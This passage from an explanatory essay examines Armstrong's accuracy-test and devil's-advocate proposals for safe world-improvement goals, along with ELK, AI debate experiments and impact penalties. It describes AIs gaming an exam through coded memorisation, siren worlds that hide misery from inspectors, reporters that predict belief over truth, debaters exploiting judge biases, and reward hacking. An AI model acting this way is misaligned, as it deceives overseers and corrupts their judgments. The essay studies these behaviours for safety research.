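Next, the designers translate the goal sentence into required changes in the variables, such as a higher mean income and a lower Gini coefficient. They check the translation by comparing how people interpret the sentence with how they interpret those changes. The result is a score for how far a world's variables have moved in the intended direction from today's values.

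The world that the sentence describes must then meet two conditions. First, its model must describe it well. Armstrong tests this with a devil's advocate, an AI that looks for important facts the model leaves out. Second, the world must have the highest score (maximising), have a good enough score (satisficing), or be drawn at random from high-scoring options (quantilising).

### Five people and three variables

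Suppose the model of the five-person economy has three variables: the number of people alive, their mean income and the Gini coefficient. The table shows how the construction would treat several changes.

| Proposed world | Alive | Mean | Gini | What rules it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 5 | 40 | 0.40 | |
| The poorest person dies | 4 | 47.5 | 0.33 | The score, if the translation protects the number alive |
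| The richest person's income doubles and the poorest person's falls from 10 to 9 | 5 | 59.8 | 0.54 | The score, because inequality rises |
| Officials record the poorest person's income as 40 | 5 | 46 | 0.30 | The accuracy test, because nobody's earnings have changed |
| 10 units move from richest to poorest, and all incomes then double because everyone works every waking hour | 5 | 80 | 0.32 | Only the requirement that the model describe the world well |
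| The same incomes, with life otherwise as before | 5 | 80 | 0.32 | Nothing |

Sen's index combined everything into one number, so the death of the poorest person showed up only as an improvement. Here the model records that five people have become four, but a score based only on the mean and the Gini still rises, so recording the death does not prevent it. The check on the translation should catch the mistake. If people saw all three changes, most would say this was not what they meant by "richer and less unequal", and the designers would then add a rule that the number alive must not fall. Armstrong gives this check a single sentence, but the example depends heavily on it.

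Keeping the variables separate also lets a score reject a policy that mainly helps the richest person, which Sen's index counted as an improvement. The score can require the world to become both richer and less unequal. It still needs a rule for comparing two worlds that both pass when one is richer and the other is more equal, and the construction does not supply one.

The last two worlds in the table have the same values for all three variables, so no score based on those variables can distinguish them. Someone told only the new mean and Gini would not know that everyone had lost their free time. Strictly, the three variables also fail the test of understandable descriptions. If all incomes doubled through overwork, without the transfer, mean income would be the only variable to change, and "40 now, 80 then" would still leave out the most important difference, the loss of free time.

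The obvious fix is to add hours worked to the model. If a candidate world then had a poisoned river, designers would see that the model also needs clean water. Armstrong suggests choosing the variables partly in this way, because a model with more variables can describe more worlds well. This improves on an ordinary objective because designers can discover a missing attribute by examining a proposed world and don't have to think of it beforehand.

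But Armstrong wants some preference for shorter lists, so that the number of variables does not become ridiculous. Long lists are also hard to understand. Doubling everyone's income would change rents, diets, traffic, retirement ages and hundreds of other things, and few people could make sense of the result from 400 old and new values. The construction therefore works best when the proposed change is modest.

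### An exam as the accuracy test

In *True understanding comes from passing exams* (2017), Armstrong had already proposed measuring people's understanding by whether they can answer questions about what they have just learned. He thinks it is fairly easy to get an AI to make true statements, because designers can make it report some formal property of its own model. But a true statement may mislead people or mean nothing to them. An AI could truthfully report that a strategy will reduce cancer without mentioning that it does so by killing everyone. It could also report that the ratio of two obscure proteins will rise, which most people would not understand.

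The exam uses two AIs and works as follows:

1. Both AIs start with the same prior *P*, a set of probabilities for the subject in question.
2. The designers select a very large number, *N*, of yes-or-no questions. Under *P*, each answer is about equally likely to be yes or no. The opposite of every question is also in the set, so exactly half the correct answers are yes.
3. The first AI receives new evidence, updates its probabilities to *P*′ and explains the subject to a person.
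4. A random draw picks one question. The second AI, which knows only *P* and cannot see or hear the person, puts the question into words that the person is likely to understand.
5. The person answers, and both AIs earn a reward if the answer is right.

Each rule blocks a way of cheating. With only a few questions, the first AI could have the person memorise the answers. If 99 per cent of the answers were no, it could tell the person to say no every time. If the second AI knew the answer, it could slip the answer into the wording. A long conversation with the person would be nearly as bad, because the second AI could work out what the first had told them and tell them what to say. *Humans as a truth channel*, the earlier post that introduced the two AIs, points out that the second AI would do best by dissecting the person, figuratively or literally, and extracting what they know.

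Running an exam after every conversation would take too long, so Armstrong has it happen at random with a small probability *ε*, which the earlier post suggests setting at about one in a thousand. The first AI cannot tell which conversations will be followed by an exam, so it has a reason to explain things properly in all of them.

In the five-person economy, questions would be about the difference between today's world and a proposed one. They might include whether the person who now earns 10 is still alive and whether anyone works more than 80 hours a week. Someone who knew only the new mean and Gini would have to guess the answers to both.

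The exam measures how often people answer correctly, but A must be either true or false, so somebody has to set a pass mark before the exam can serve as the accuracy test. One question per exam is enough for training an AI over thousands of conversations, because luck averages out. It is not enough to establish that one person has understood one description, because someone who guesses is right half the time. Even with ten questions, a guesser would get at least eight right about once in 18 attempts.

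### Passing without understanding

One commenter thought the two AIs could succeed without teaching the person anything. The first AI would compress its advice into a short code and have the person memorise it with a memory palace, a technique that links each item to a place in an imagined building. The second AI would then turn a question about proteins into something like "Is the third object in the memory palace a warm colour?" The person would answer correctly without knowing anything about proteins.

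Armstrong accepted that this could work if the person could and would memorise the code. He considered the trick brittle, since both AIs would need to know the exact sequence of objects, and designers might break it by making the AIs less sure about each other. He was most unsure whether memorised data would do better than something like understanding when there were more than a billion possible questions. Under the LessWrong copy of *True understanding comes from passing exams*, another commenter described the same danger as a compressed table of questions and answers. Armstrong replied that a human mind would have to run the table, which understanding would help it do. This is a fair answer if the pass mark is high, but with a low pass mark a short code only has to do a little better than guessing.

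A more damaging objection is that the questions may miss what matters. New evidence may change thousands of an AI's probabilities, most of which may matter to nobody. A person could answer questions about all the unimportant changes and still miss the one they would care about. Armstrong agreed that this was a problem. One idea from the discussion was a third AI that would write the questions and earn a reward when the first AI could answer them but the person could not. This would give the third AI a reason to write impossible questions, so its reward would need further adjustment.

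The same commenter worried that the two AIs could rarely share a prior and differ only by a known piece of evidence. Designers might have to roll one AI back to an earlier state, and sometimes no suitable earlier state would have existed. Armstrong thought this less serious, because designers at least had a clear target.

Another reader doubted that suitable questions exist. A computer can easily produce questions such as whether the 2,356th parameter of a system will exceed 21.783 after a certain time, but it is hard to see how to put them in human terms. This reader also noticed that the exam needs separate protection against an AI that alters the person's mind in some terrible way. *Humans as a truth channel* likewise sets aside direct manipulation of the person.

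### Which facts matter

In *Understanding the important facts*, published four months after the exam proposal, Armstrong (2017) tried to solve the problem of trivial questions. An AI rewarded for people's general understanding might teach them about air pressure in Antarctica when they would rather know whether any free humans are left.

He defines an accuracy-increasing statement as one that improves a person's understanding when they hear it. A person understands the important facts about a world if no short statement of this kind would radically change their view of how good that world is. Hearing that everyone in the world is under the influence of brain slugs would, in his example, cause such a change. Nobody has to list the important facts in advance, because a fact is important if it would change the person's mind.

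The overworked economy fails this test because the sentence "Everyone now works every waking hour" is short and true, and it would change most people's opinion of that world if they had heard only about its higher incomes.

Armstrong saw that an AI could also present harmless facts in the worst possible light, so he amended the definition to allow for statements that change a person's view if further accurate statements would change it back. For example, someone alarmed by the brain slugs might be reassured to learn that they are a popular kind of hat in which people store backup memories.

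The amendment creates a new difficulty, because a third statement, perhaps that the hats are compulsory, could undo the second. The definition does not specify who makes the final statement, so a person's verdict could depend on when the conversation stops. The word "short" also matters, because a serious fault in an economic system may take a whole book to explain.

### Worlds unlike our own

Armstrong acknowledges that, even with a perfect exam, the description of a variable is accurate only in worlds that differ little from the present one. "Number of people alive" is easy to understand today, but if people could copy their minds into computers, a world might contain five bodies and five million copies, and the phrase would no longer be informative. Mean income could become misleading in a more familiar way. If every employer paid staff in tokens that only the company shop accepted, income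 could double on paper while people had less choice about what to buy.

Armstrong adds that people may leave out variables they care about, because they rarely think about the background features of their own lives. Few people would list being able to walk to the shops without asking permission, for example. Some candidate worlds may also be what he calls siren worlds, designed to look good and hide their faults.

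These problems get worse as optimisation pressure rises, because a system searching for the highest score will usually choose a world far from the present one, where the descriptions are least reliable. The requirement that the model describe the world well should exclude such a world, but people rely partly on the same descriptions to apply that requirement.

The person judging may also have no view yet on what they are judging, and an accurate description cannot settle what they think. *Beyond the human training distribution* discusses an AI running a company that could create a new kind of teddy, which raises questions about the use of human tissue and about sentient beings in a master–servant relationship. Most people have no settled opinion on such a product. They would have to reason from analogies, and different analogies lead to different answers.

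### Carrying a concept into new circumstances

By 2022 Armstrong was working on this problem at a company, Aligned AI. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, he calls it model splintering, which happens when the model of the world changes and the concepts behind a goal break down. Concept extrapolation means extending the old concept sensibly to the new model. Sometimes this is trivial, since a car in a new colour is still a car. Physicists extended the concept of energy from Newton's physics to relativity, and the two versions are clearly continuous. Temperature, however, has at least two modern successors, one in the equations of physics and one in the study of how hot or cold people feel.

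Equality is one of Armstrong's favourite examples. The American declaration that all men are created equal eventually supported votes for women, which its writers did not intend. He considers this a successful extrapolation. He also says that legal equality simplifies many conflicting feelings about fairness and permits a great deal of inequality. People who started over from the same feelings might arrive at a different principle. "Less unequal" could therefore come to mean equality before the law or equality of income, and the Gini coefficient measures only the second.

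If several extrapolations seem reasonable, Armstrong suggests combining them so that the system does not sacrifice any of them. One way is to add their logarithms. Suppose a system can divide 10 units of effort between two kinds of equality. The amounts add up to 10 however the system divides them. The sum of their natural logarithms is 3.2 for an even split but 2.2 for a split of 9 and 1, and it falls without limit as either amount approaches zero.

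Filan objected that some extrapolations are exact opposites. Suppose someone wants a high bank balance now. They might always want one, or they might want a low balance once the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record that keeps growing, reaches a certain length. Their behaviour so far fits both possibilities. Once the blockchain reaches that length, no compromise can satisfy both, and averaging them would make the system indifferent to the balance.

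Armstrong replied that a system should ignore a sudden reversal unless there is evidence for it, just as people ignore strange hypotheses about the physical world. Filan asked how a programmer would write that rule. Armstrong proposed rating the candidates on several criteria together, including simplicity, freedom from unexplained reversals and agreement with what people want their values to be like. The criteria are sensible, but a programmer would still have to define an unexplained reversal. Armstrong described the conservative combination as a placeholder for a full method.

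The approach requires less of designers at the start. According to *Different views of alignment have different consequences*, the conventional view is that an alignment method must be almost perfect, because a sufficiently clever AI can get round a combination of imperfect ones. Concept extrapolation aims to carry a method that works now safely into the next environment. Designers of a world-improvement goal could begin with today's meaning of "income" and revise it when the economy changed. But mistakes could build up. If each of 20 revisions had an independent 5 per cent chance of going wrong, the chance of all 20 going right would be only 36 per cent.

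### Tests with pictures and a platform game

Armstrong told Filan that the harder task is getting the right extrapolation onto the list of candidates. If an AI that has learned from videos of happy people is unsure whether its goal is more such videos or more happy people, he thinks most of the problem is already solved, because someone can tell it which is right.

Aligned AI built a benchmark to test this step. In the training pictures, every smiling face had the word "happy" on it and every unsmiling face had the word "sad", so a system could learn to sort them by the expression or by the text. The system was then given pictures in which the expression and the text conflicted. To succeed, it had to detect the conflict and produce both possible rules.

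A simpler test used pictures of one handwritten digit above another. The training set contained only pairs of zeros and pairs of ones. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit, but a computer could also sort the pictures by any one of hundreds of small curves. Unlabelled pictures of a zero above a one show that the two digits can vary separately. Armstrong concluded that ordinary experience can reveal which ambiguities matter, without any new instructions. The method needed only fairly standard training techniques.

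*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of agents that keep their skills in a new setting but pursue the wrong goal. In its best-known example, an agent learns to play CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the far right. When the coin is moved, the agent still avoids the obstacles and runs to the right, ignoring the coin. Langosco and colleagues argue that this might be more dangerous than a loss of skill, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad states, a point for which they cite theorems by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell.

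Aligned AI later reported a solution. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) describe ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), an agent that solves the challenge without new reward information in the changed levels. They conclude that the problem of extending an underdefined goal is solvable, and that their result points to how people could trust autonomous agents even in novel and critical situations.

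The result matters because the agent had to find the intended goal without further help. But the broader conclusion goes well beyond the game used in the test. The company that developed the method also ran the test, and it calls the game a simplified example. The coin and the right-hand wall are easy to tell apart, and anyone watching knows which one the designers meant. "Less unequal" has many more possible meanings, and people disagree about them.

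Other uses of concept extrapolation are still mostly proposals. *Concept Extrapolation* (2023), an introduction to the idea, applies it to Goodhart's law and to wireheading, in which an AI manipulates its own reward or feedback. For example, an AI that could extrapolate the concept of income would recognise that income figures no longer measure income once they have been falsified.

### From a formal test to a learned skill

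In *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (August 2026), Armstrong still argues that this ability, which he now calls value generalisation, is vital for AI alignment. His plan for developing it requires grants or investment, a small research team and modest computing power.

He has also become much more sceptical of formal definitions. *Value generalisation Theory of Change* examines the idea of relying on uncoerced feedback from a reliably informed human. An AI cannot report everything, so it has to decide what is important, such as whether to mention the suffering of insects. That becomes harder as situations grow stranger. Coercion is also hard to define. "Do this or your child dies; no time to explain" puts extreme pressure on a parent, but parents would want to hear it if it were true. They would not want an AI to create the danger so that it could truthfully give the warning.

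Armstrong concludes that "reliably informed" has a meaning but no formal definition that would hold in every future. He calls the rigour of highly formal alignment plans an illusion, because it lasts only while their terms keep their original connection to the world. This counts against his own 2017 construction, which assumes a function that returns "true" whenever a person has accurately understood a difference between worlds. He still thinks some ways of informing people are clearly better than others, and hopes an AI could learn to recognise them.

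An AI that learned to do this as well as people can would hardly need the rest of the construction, and designers could give it a few short principles. Armstrong compares such an AI to Frodo in *The Lord of the Rings*, who can follow an instruction to throw the ring into Mount Doom without a list of exceptions. A weaker version of the skill would still be useful, because an AI that noticed when "income" or "alive" no longer meant what it used to could stop and consult someone.

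Armstrong doubts that current language models can do this reliably. In *Value generalisation 2* (2026), he divides the skill into three steps: noticing that a situation is new, choosing the concepts that bear on it, and reasoning from those concepts to a verdict. He thinks language models are good at the reasoning but often fail at the first two steps. He has not published all the details of his plan for fixing this, so outsiders cannot yet judge the method. He also warns that the research is dangerous, because a system that generalises values better will probably become more capable in other ways. He would rather develop the skill in weak systems than add it to strong ones later.

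Armstrong illustrates this with an old story in which Plato defined a human being as a featherless biped and Diogenes answered by holding up a plucked chicken. Armstrong described the scene to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 without using the word "chicken", saying instead that Diogenes held a small, pale fellow by the neck and argued that the fellow was too stupid to be human. Claude replied that the fellow was clearly human. Its response mentioned the resemblance to the old story and recommended using a chicken, but did not raise the possibility that the fellow was one.

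A commenter thought the test unfair because people who watched Diogenes would have seen the bird, whereas Claude had only a few misleading words. Armstrong agreed that a system trained to describe scenes could solve this case, but he expected it to fail in others. The objection is a good defence of Claude, and it also exposes a problem for the accuracy test. Like Claude, a person judging a proposed world has only a description and cannot look at the world itself.

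## Can anyone check what such a description leaves out?

A list of variables is a safe guide to a proposed world only if it omits nothing that people would care about. Armstrong had already argued in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014) that letting people inspect a world before anyone brings it about, in as much detail as they like, fails as a check for omissions when a powerful search picks the worlds they inspect.

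### Worlds that pass inspection

Armstrong imagines an evil superintelligent AI that hides its motives. Its makers have confined it to proposing future worlds, each with a plan for bringing it about, which people approve or reject. The AI has to do this honestly, so it can do harm only through its choice of worlds. It would propose a siren world, one that people find irresistible and that conceals as much misery as possible. A whole future contains far more detail than anyone can examine, so the AI could hide a great deal in it.

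The argument also works without an evil AI. If siren worlds are possible, a neutral program that searches all possible worlds for the one inspectors like best may find one. It may also find a marketing world, which hides no deliberate harm but appeals to inspectors more than any other world. A marketing world can still be terrible, because the search selects only for how good a world looks. Armstrong compares independently happy people with puppets whose owner can make them appear to feel anything. The puppets will score higher on any test of visible happiness, since happy people don't spend all day displaying it.

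Adding more checks does not remove the problem. Suppose inspectors read a statistical summary, run an automated test and then look at a few simulated homes. A search for the world that does best on all three will select for good statistics, a clean test result and charming hosts. If the checks are independent and each catches 99 per cent of bad worlds, only one bad world in a million passes all three, but a large enough search will still find some of these. Armstrong therefore prefers limited searches.

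Commenters on the post disagreed about how much this matters. One asked how anyone could search through possible universes when no computer can simulate even one planet in full. Armstrong replied that the same problem arises when an AI simulates the results of its own plan and someone glances at them before approving the plan. This is a good reply because the problem can then arise from a single persuasive plan, without any search by the people in charge.

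Another commenter thought that good things tend to occur together, so a search for a society with a low abortion rate would probably find one that also had less poverty and fewer unwanted pregnancies. Armstrong answered that the world with the *lowest* abortion rate might have no conceptions, or no people. The commenter is probably right about modest improvements, since the resulting societies would resemble ones that already exist. Strong optimisation leads to worlds where good things may no longer occur together.

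Others thought Armstrong had understated the danger. An AI whose values are almost right could produce worlds that look excellent but have a serious flaw, and such worlds might be common. Picking at random from the acceptable worlds would then be unsafe too. Inspection itself could also do harm. In one commenter's example, an inspector looks at a random spot in a predicted future, sees a billboard with a persuasive case for building a dangerous machine, and builds it.

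### An AI that argues against the proposal

Armstrong's 2017 construction gives the job of finding faults to another AI, the devil's advocate. For a proposed world *ω* with model *M*(*ω*), the advocate must produce a statement *s* that meets these requirements:

- *s* passes the accuracy test, so A(*h*, *s*, *w*, *ω*) is true.
- The model does not already convey *s*. Adding *s* to the variables' descriptions and values must give a more accurate picture than they give alone.
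- The person agrees that *s* is important. Armstrong considers requiring them to agree that it is also bad.

Other AIs may defend the proposed world before the person decides, but they too must use only accurate descriptions. If the advocate loses, the model counts as a good description of the world.

Suppose the model of the five-person economy has four variables: the number of people alive, mean income, the Gini coefficient and hours worked. In the proposed world, all five people are alive, mean income has risen from 40 to 80, the Gini has fallen from 0.40 to 0.32, and hours worked are unchanged. There is also a new law that forbids anyone to leave their job, which none of the four variables records.

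The advocate might say, "People earn more and incomes are more equal, but nobody may leave their job." The advocate mentions the gains because the accuracy test covers the whole difference between the two worlds, and someone who heard only about the law might picture a poorer country. The statement also adds something the variables don't convey. A defending AI could reply that only one of the five had changed jobs in the past decade, and that employers can no longer dismiss anyone. The advocate could answer that a worker whose manager hits them can no longer leave. If the person agrees this is important, the model has failed, and the designers can add the freedom to change jobs to its variables.

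The next search, though, may find a world in which people are allowed to leave their jobs but lose their pensions if they do. The advocate has to catch that too, and every later variation.

The procedure also treats the advocate's failure to find a fault as evidence that there is none. That is reasonable only if the advocate is about as capable as the system that designed the world, and if its training rewards it for winning. An advocate rewarded whenever people approved a world would have an incentive not to mention the law. A zero-sum reward, in which one side gains exactly what the other loses, removes that incentive.

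### Why a test of accuracy might reward belief

The advocate also needs a reliable accuracy test, and *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) explains why it is hard to train an AI to provide one. It describes an AI that guards a diamond and earns a reward when people see the diamond on camera. If a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens, people still see a diamond and give the reward. Training therefore favours plans that make people believe the diamond is safe, whether or not it is.

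Researchers at the Alignment Research Center considered adding a reporter, a component trained to report the information the guard AI has. It might learn to report that information faithfully or to predict what a person would believe. Both kinds of reporter give the same answers on the training examples if people label them all correctly, but the one that predicts beliefs fits the labels better if even one is wrong. Similarly, an accuracy test trained on people's verdicts could reject a true warning about the employment law because it sounds far-fetched.

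One proposed remedy is to penalise complicated reporters, since translating what the AI already knows should be simpler than simulating a person. The researchers objected that this fails if the AI's concepts are very unlike ours. If the AI represents the diamond atom by atom, translating its knowledge might be more complicated than simulating a person. They discussed about a dozen remedies and found none entirely satisfactory, though they wanted a method that would work even in the worst case.

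### Debate in theory

The closest tested method is AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two AIs argue for opposing answers and a person decides who is right. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than lying convincingly. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the main theoretical result, which is that a judge with limited time can settle any question in PSPACE if both sides argue perfectly. PSPACE is the very large class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

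The judge can do this because the debaters narrow the dispute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that submits a long piece of software. Its opponent claims that one function returns a wrong value. The argument moves to a single step, then to a code library that the step uses, and finally to which version of the library is installed. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the program. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) concludes that a judge needs to inspect very few bits of a debate's transcript, even for complex tasks.

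A dishonest debater can exploit this narrowing by breaking an easy question into parts that nobody can settle. Both debaters may know that the argument contains a mistake, but the honest one can't find it. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem, and it appeared in early experiments as well as in theory.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules to deal with this problem. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low. Suppose the prover claims that a proposed economy takes away no important freedom, and supports this with fifty smaller claims, each about a different area of life. If neither AI can tell which claim is false, the prover can't reliably find a mistaken probability, so the estimator can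 win by rating the claims cautiously.

However, some true arguments also lose. If all fifty claims must hold and each independently has a 99 per cent chance of being true, the whole argument has a 61 per cent chance of being true. At 98 per cent each, that falls to 36 per cent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues guarantee an honest prover a win only when its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in these probabilities do not greatly change the conclusion. The method would therefore reject some good worlds, which is safer than accepting bad ones. An earlier version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly, and three of the team found and fixed the error.

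### Debate in experiments

Early experiments gave mixed results. In 2024 Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. That same year, a team led by Zachary Kenton found much weaker effects when the judge had the same information as the debaters. The devil's advocate is in a position closer to that of Khan's debaters, since it knows things about the proposed world that the judge doesn't.

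Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested both methods on people judging claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested human judges and a range of AI judges on little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as both debaters. The table gives the share of correct answers before and after each method.

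| Source | Judge | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | People | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 84.4% → 76.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4% | Not tested |

Debate helped people in both experiments. The 16-point gain in the later one looks larger than it is, because the debate group started ten points below the consultancy group. The two groups finished nine points apart, and 57.6 per cent is not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Panels did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent when several people voted after reading the debate and more confident votes counted for more. Discussing the question as a group after the debate brought no further improvement.

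Consultancy was also a weak baseline in Carro and colleagues' experiment, because the consultant had to argue for the false answer half the time. An adviser free to give the answer it believes might do much better. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reported no known public test in which any such method had beaten this kind of open consultancy with human judges and a leading AI model.

Reading debates helped AI judges less reliably than it helped people. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse after reading them, though the fall could be due to chance, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, dropped from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. A search that proposed thousands of worlds would need AI judges, because it would produce far too many debates for people to judge.

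*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) helps explain why the results vary. In its version of debate, one AI solves a programming task or logic puzzle, and a critic says whether the solution is right. The critic's role is close to that of the devil's advocate, which also attacks a proposal without offering its own. The critic helped a weaker AI judge in three of the five pairs of models tested, mainly by stopping it from accepting wrong solutions.

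In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge also checked the solution less often once a critic had spoken, and treated the critic's objection as testimony to summarise. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference in any pair. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but the results suggest that an advocate is most useful when it makes a short claim that the judge then checks. For example, a judge who can read the law can check the claim "Nobody may leave their job".

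### Training an advocate to win

In most of these experiments, the debaters had not been trained to win debates. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model at Google DeepMind to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. When the same model also learned to play the critic, its accuracy peaked at about 75 per cent instead of 73, and stayed near the peak for much longer. A model trained with an automatic answer checker reached 77 per cent.

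This is encouraging evidence that an opponent can protect a judge under optimisation pressure. But in early trials without a word limit, the critic's attacks grew longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this, but sometimes prevented the critic from explaining itself properly. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge by default unless designers restrict them. A devil's advocate with no such limit might persuade people to reject every proposed world, including the good ones.

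Similar tricks can sway people. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge debates about detective stories. One AI accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used extra length, needless jargon, a logical fallacy or an early claim meant to anchor the judge's view. These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right.

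The debaters could not invent evidence, so a rule allowing only accurate facts would not have prevented the effect. The figure probably overstates the effect of an average trick, because Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the trick had already swayed at least one AI judge. They also could not establish an effect for any individual trick.

### When agreement decides the answer

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first released in June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford had people discuss British policy questions by text and rate their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated. AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test, also compared with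 an unrelated chat, an AI raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they give. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited them to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people were largely unable to tell which claims were false. An AI defending the proposed economy could bury one sentence about the employment law under dozens of true statements about rising incomes.

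The study doesn't show that debate fails, because nobody argued the other side. An opponent could point out the sentence that mattered, and equal word limits would stop either AI from winning just by writing more.

Armstrong's requirement that the person agree a fact is important raises a harder problem. Researchers can tell when a judge has made a mistake about a maths problem or the culprit in a detective story, because there is a correct answer, but nobody can look up whether the freedom to leave a job matters more than a doubled income. The person's agreement is the only test, so an AI that persuades the person has met the requirement. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 48 per cent of people who at first opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI.

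Most of that influence had faded when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. The average effect of talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Designers could ask the judges for a second verdict some months after the debate, before anyone acts on the first, though by then the judges may also have forgotten the advocate's best argument.

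## Does it help to limit how much is changed, or how hard the AI searches?

A devil's advocate has to find the hidden faults in a plan, which gets harder as the search that produced the plan gets more powerful. Designers could instead restrain the system that proposes the plans, either by penalising it for changing the world or by stopping it from searching for the best possible plan. Neither method requires a complete list of what people value.

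### A penalty for making a difference

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose giving an AI the objective

*U* = *u* − *μR*.

Here *u* is the ordinary goal, *R* measures the AI's impact on the world, and *μ* (mu) sets how much impact matters. *u* has a ceiling so that a huge success cannot make up for a huge impact. For the goal sentence, the ceiling could be a particular level of income.

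Impact is measured against a world in which the AI was never switched on. To make that world a real possibility, the signal that starts the AI passes through something noisy, such as an unstable gas, that has a tiny chance of blocking it.

Everything an AI does changes something, if only the position of a few atoms, so *R* has to ignore trivial differences. One version describes each possible world by the values of millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. *R* is then the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any one combination of values:

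*R* = max |*P*(combination | AI on) − *P*(combination | AI off)|.

An AI that took over the planet could hardly avoid changing these probabilities. Accidental effects add little to the measured impact, because nobody can predict them. If the AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter who then decides a close election, its impact still counts as low.

However, the formula can miss large changes. Suppose the world has a million equally likely outcomes without the AI, and a million completely different ones with it. No outcome's probability has changed by more than one in a million, so *R* is almost zero. Adding up the differences in probability would detect the change. Armstrong and Levinstein offer several other measures, including how much evidence a future observer would need to tell whether the AI had ever run.

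### Compared with what?

Later researchers tested impact penalties in gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds where an agent moves one square at a time. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) found that the wrong baseline, the state the actual world is compared with, can give an agent a reason to do harm. The table gives a known failure for each baseline and a possible equivalent in an economy.

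| Baseline | Known failure | Possible equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| The world at the start | The agent takes sushi off a conveyor belt so that a customer cannot eat it | Keeping every failing firm open |
| The world if the agent had never acted | The agent rescues a vase from the belt, collects its reward and puts the vase back to break | Raising wages, collecting the reward and lowering them again |
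| The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | A self-driving car pays no penalty for spilling coffee, because doing nothing would have caused a crash | An AI that runs the pension system pays no penalty for missing some payments, because doing nothing would have stopped them all |

The last baseline worked best in the experiments, though these did not include the car example, which is hypothetical. This baseline also needs a forecast of later effects. When an agent puts a vase on a moving belt, nothing has broken yet, so the penalty has to account for what will happen to the vase further along.

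### Counting lost options

Designers must also decide how to measure the size of a change. One simple measure is whether the agent could still return to the baseline state, but this gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. An agent that has to break one therefore has no reason to spare the others.

Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability, which measures how much harder it has become to reach each of the *N* possible states:

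penalty = (1/*N*) × Σ max(reach if idle − reach now, 0).

States that take more steps to reach have lower reachability, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose an agent has to push a box out of its way, and neither available push can be fully undone. If pushing the box to the side puts 5 of 100 states out of reach and pushing it into a corner puts 60 out of reach, the penalties are 0.05 and 0.6. In the experiments, agents with this penalty took a longer route to keep the box out of the corner.

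Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, count goals instead of states. Their method, AUP for short, gives the agent some auxiliary goals and penalises it for changing how well it could achieve them:

*R*_AUP = *R* − *λ* × Σ|*Qᵢ*(action) − *Qᵢ*(nothing)| / Σ*Qᵢ*(nothing).

*R* is now the reward for the main task, *Qᵢ* is the best score the AI could still expect on auxiliary goal *i*, and *λ* (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, a clean river and a busy port, and the AI could score 10 on each if it did nothing now. A quick plan earns a reward of 1 but ruins the river, so the penalty before multiplying by *λ* is 10/20, or 0.5. A slower plan earns 0.9 and leaves both scores unchanged. If *λ* is 0.67, the quick plan is worth about 0.67 after the penalty, so the AI chooses the slower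 one. If *λ* is 0.1, the quick plan is worth 0.95, so the AI chooses it.

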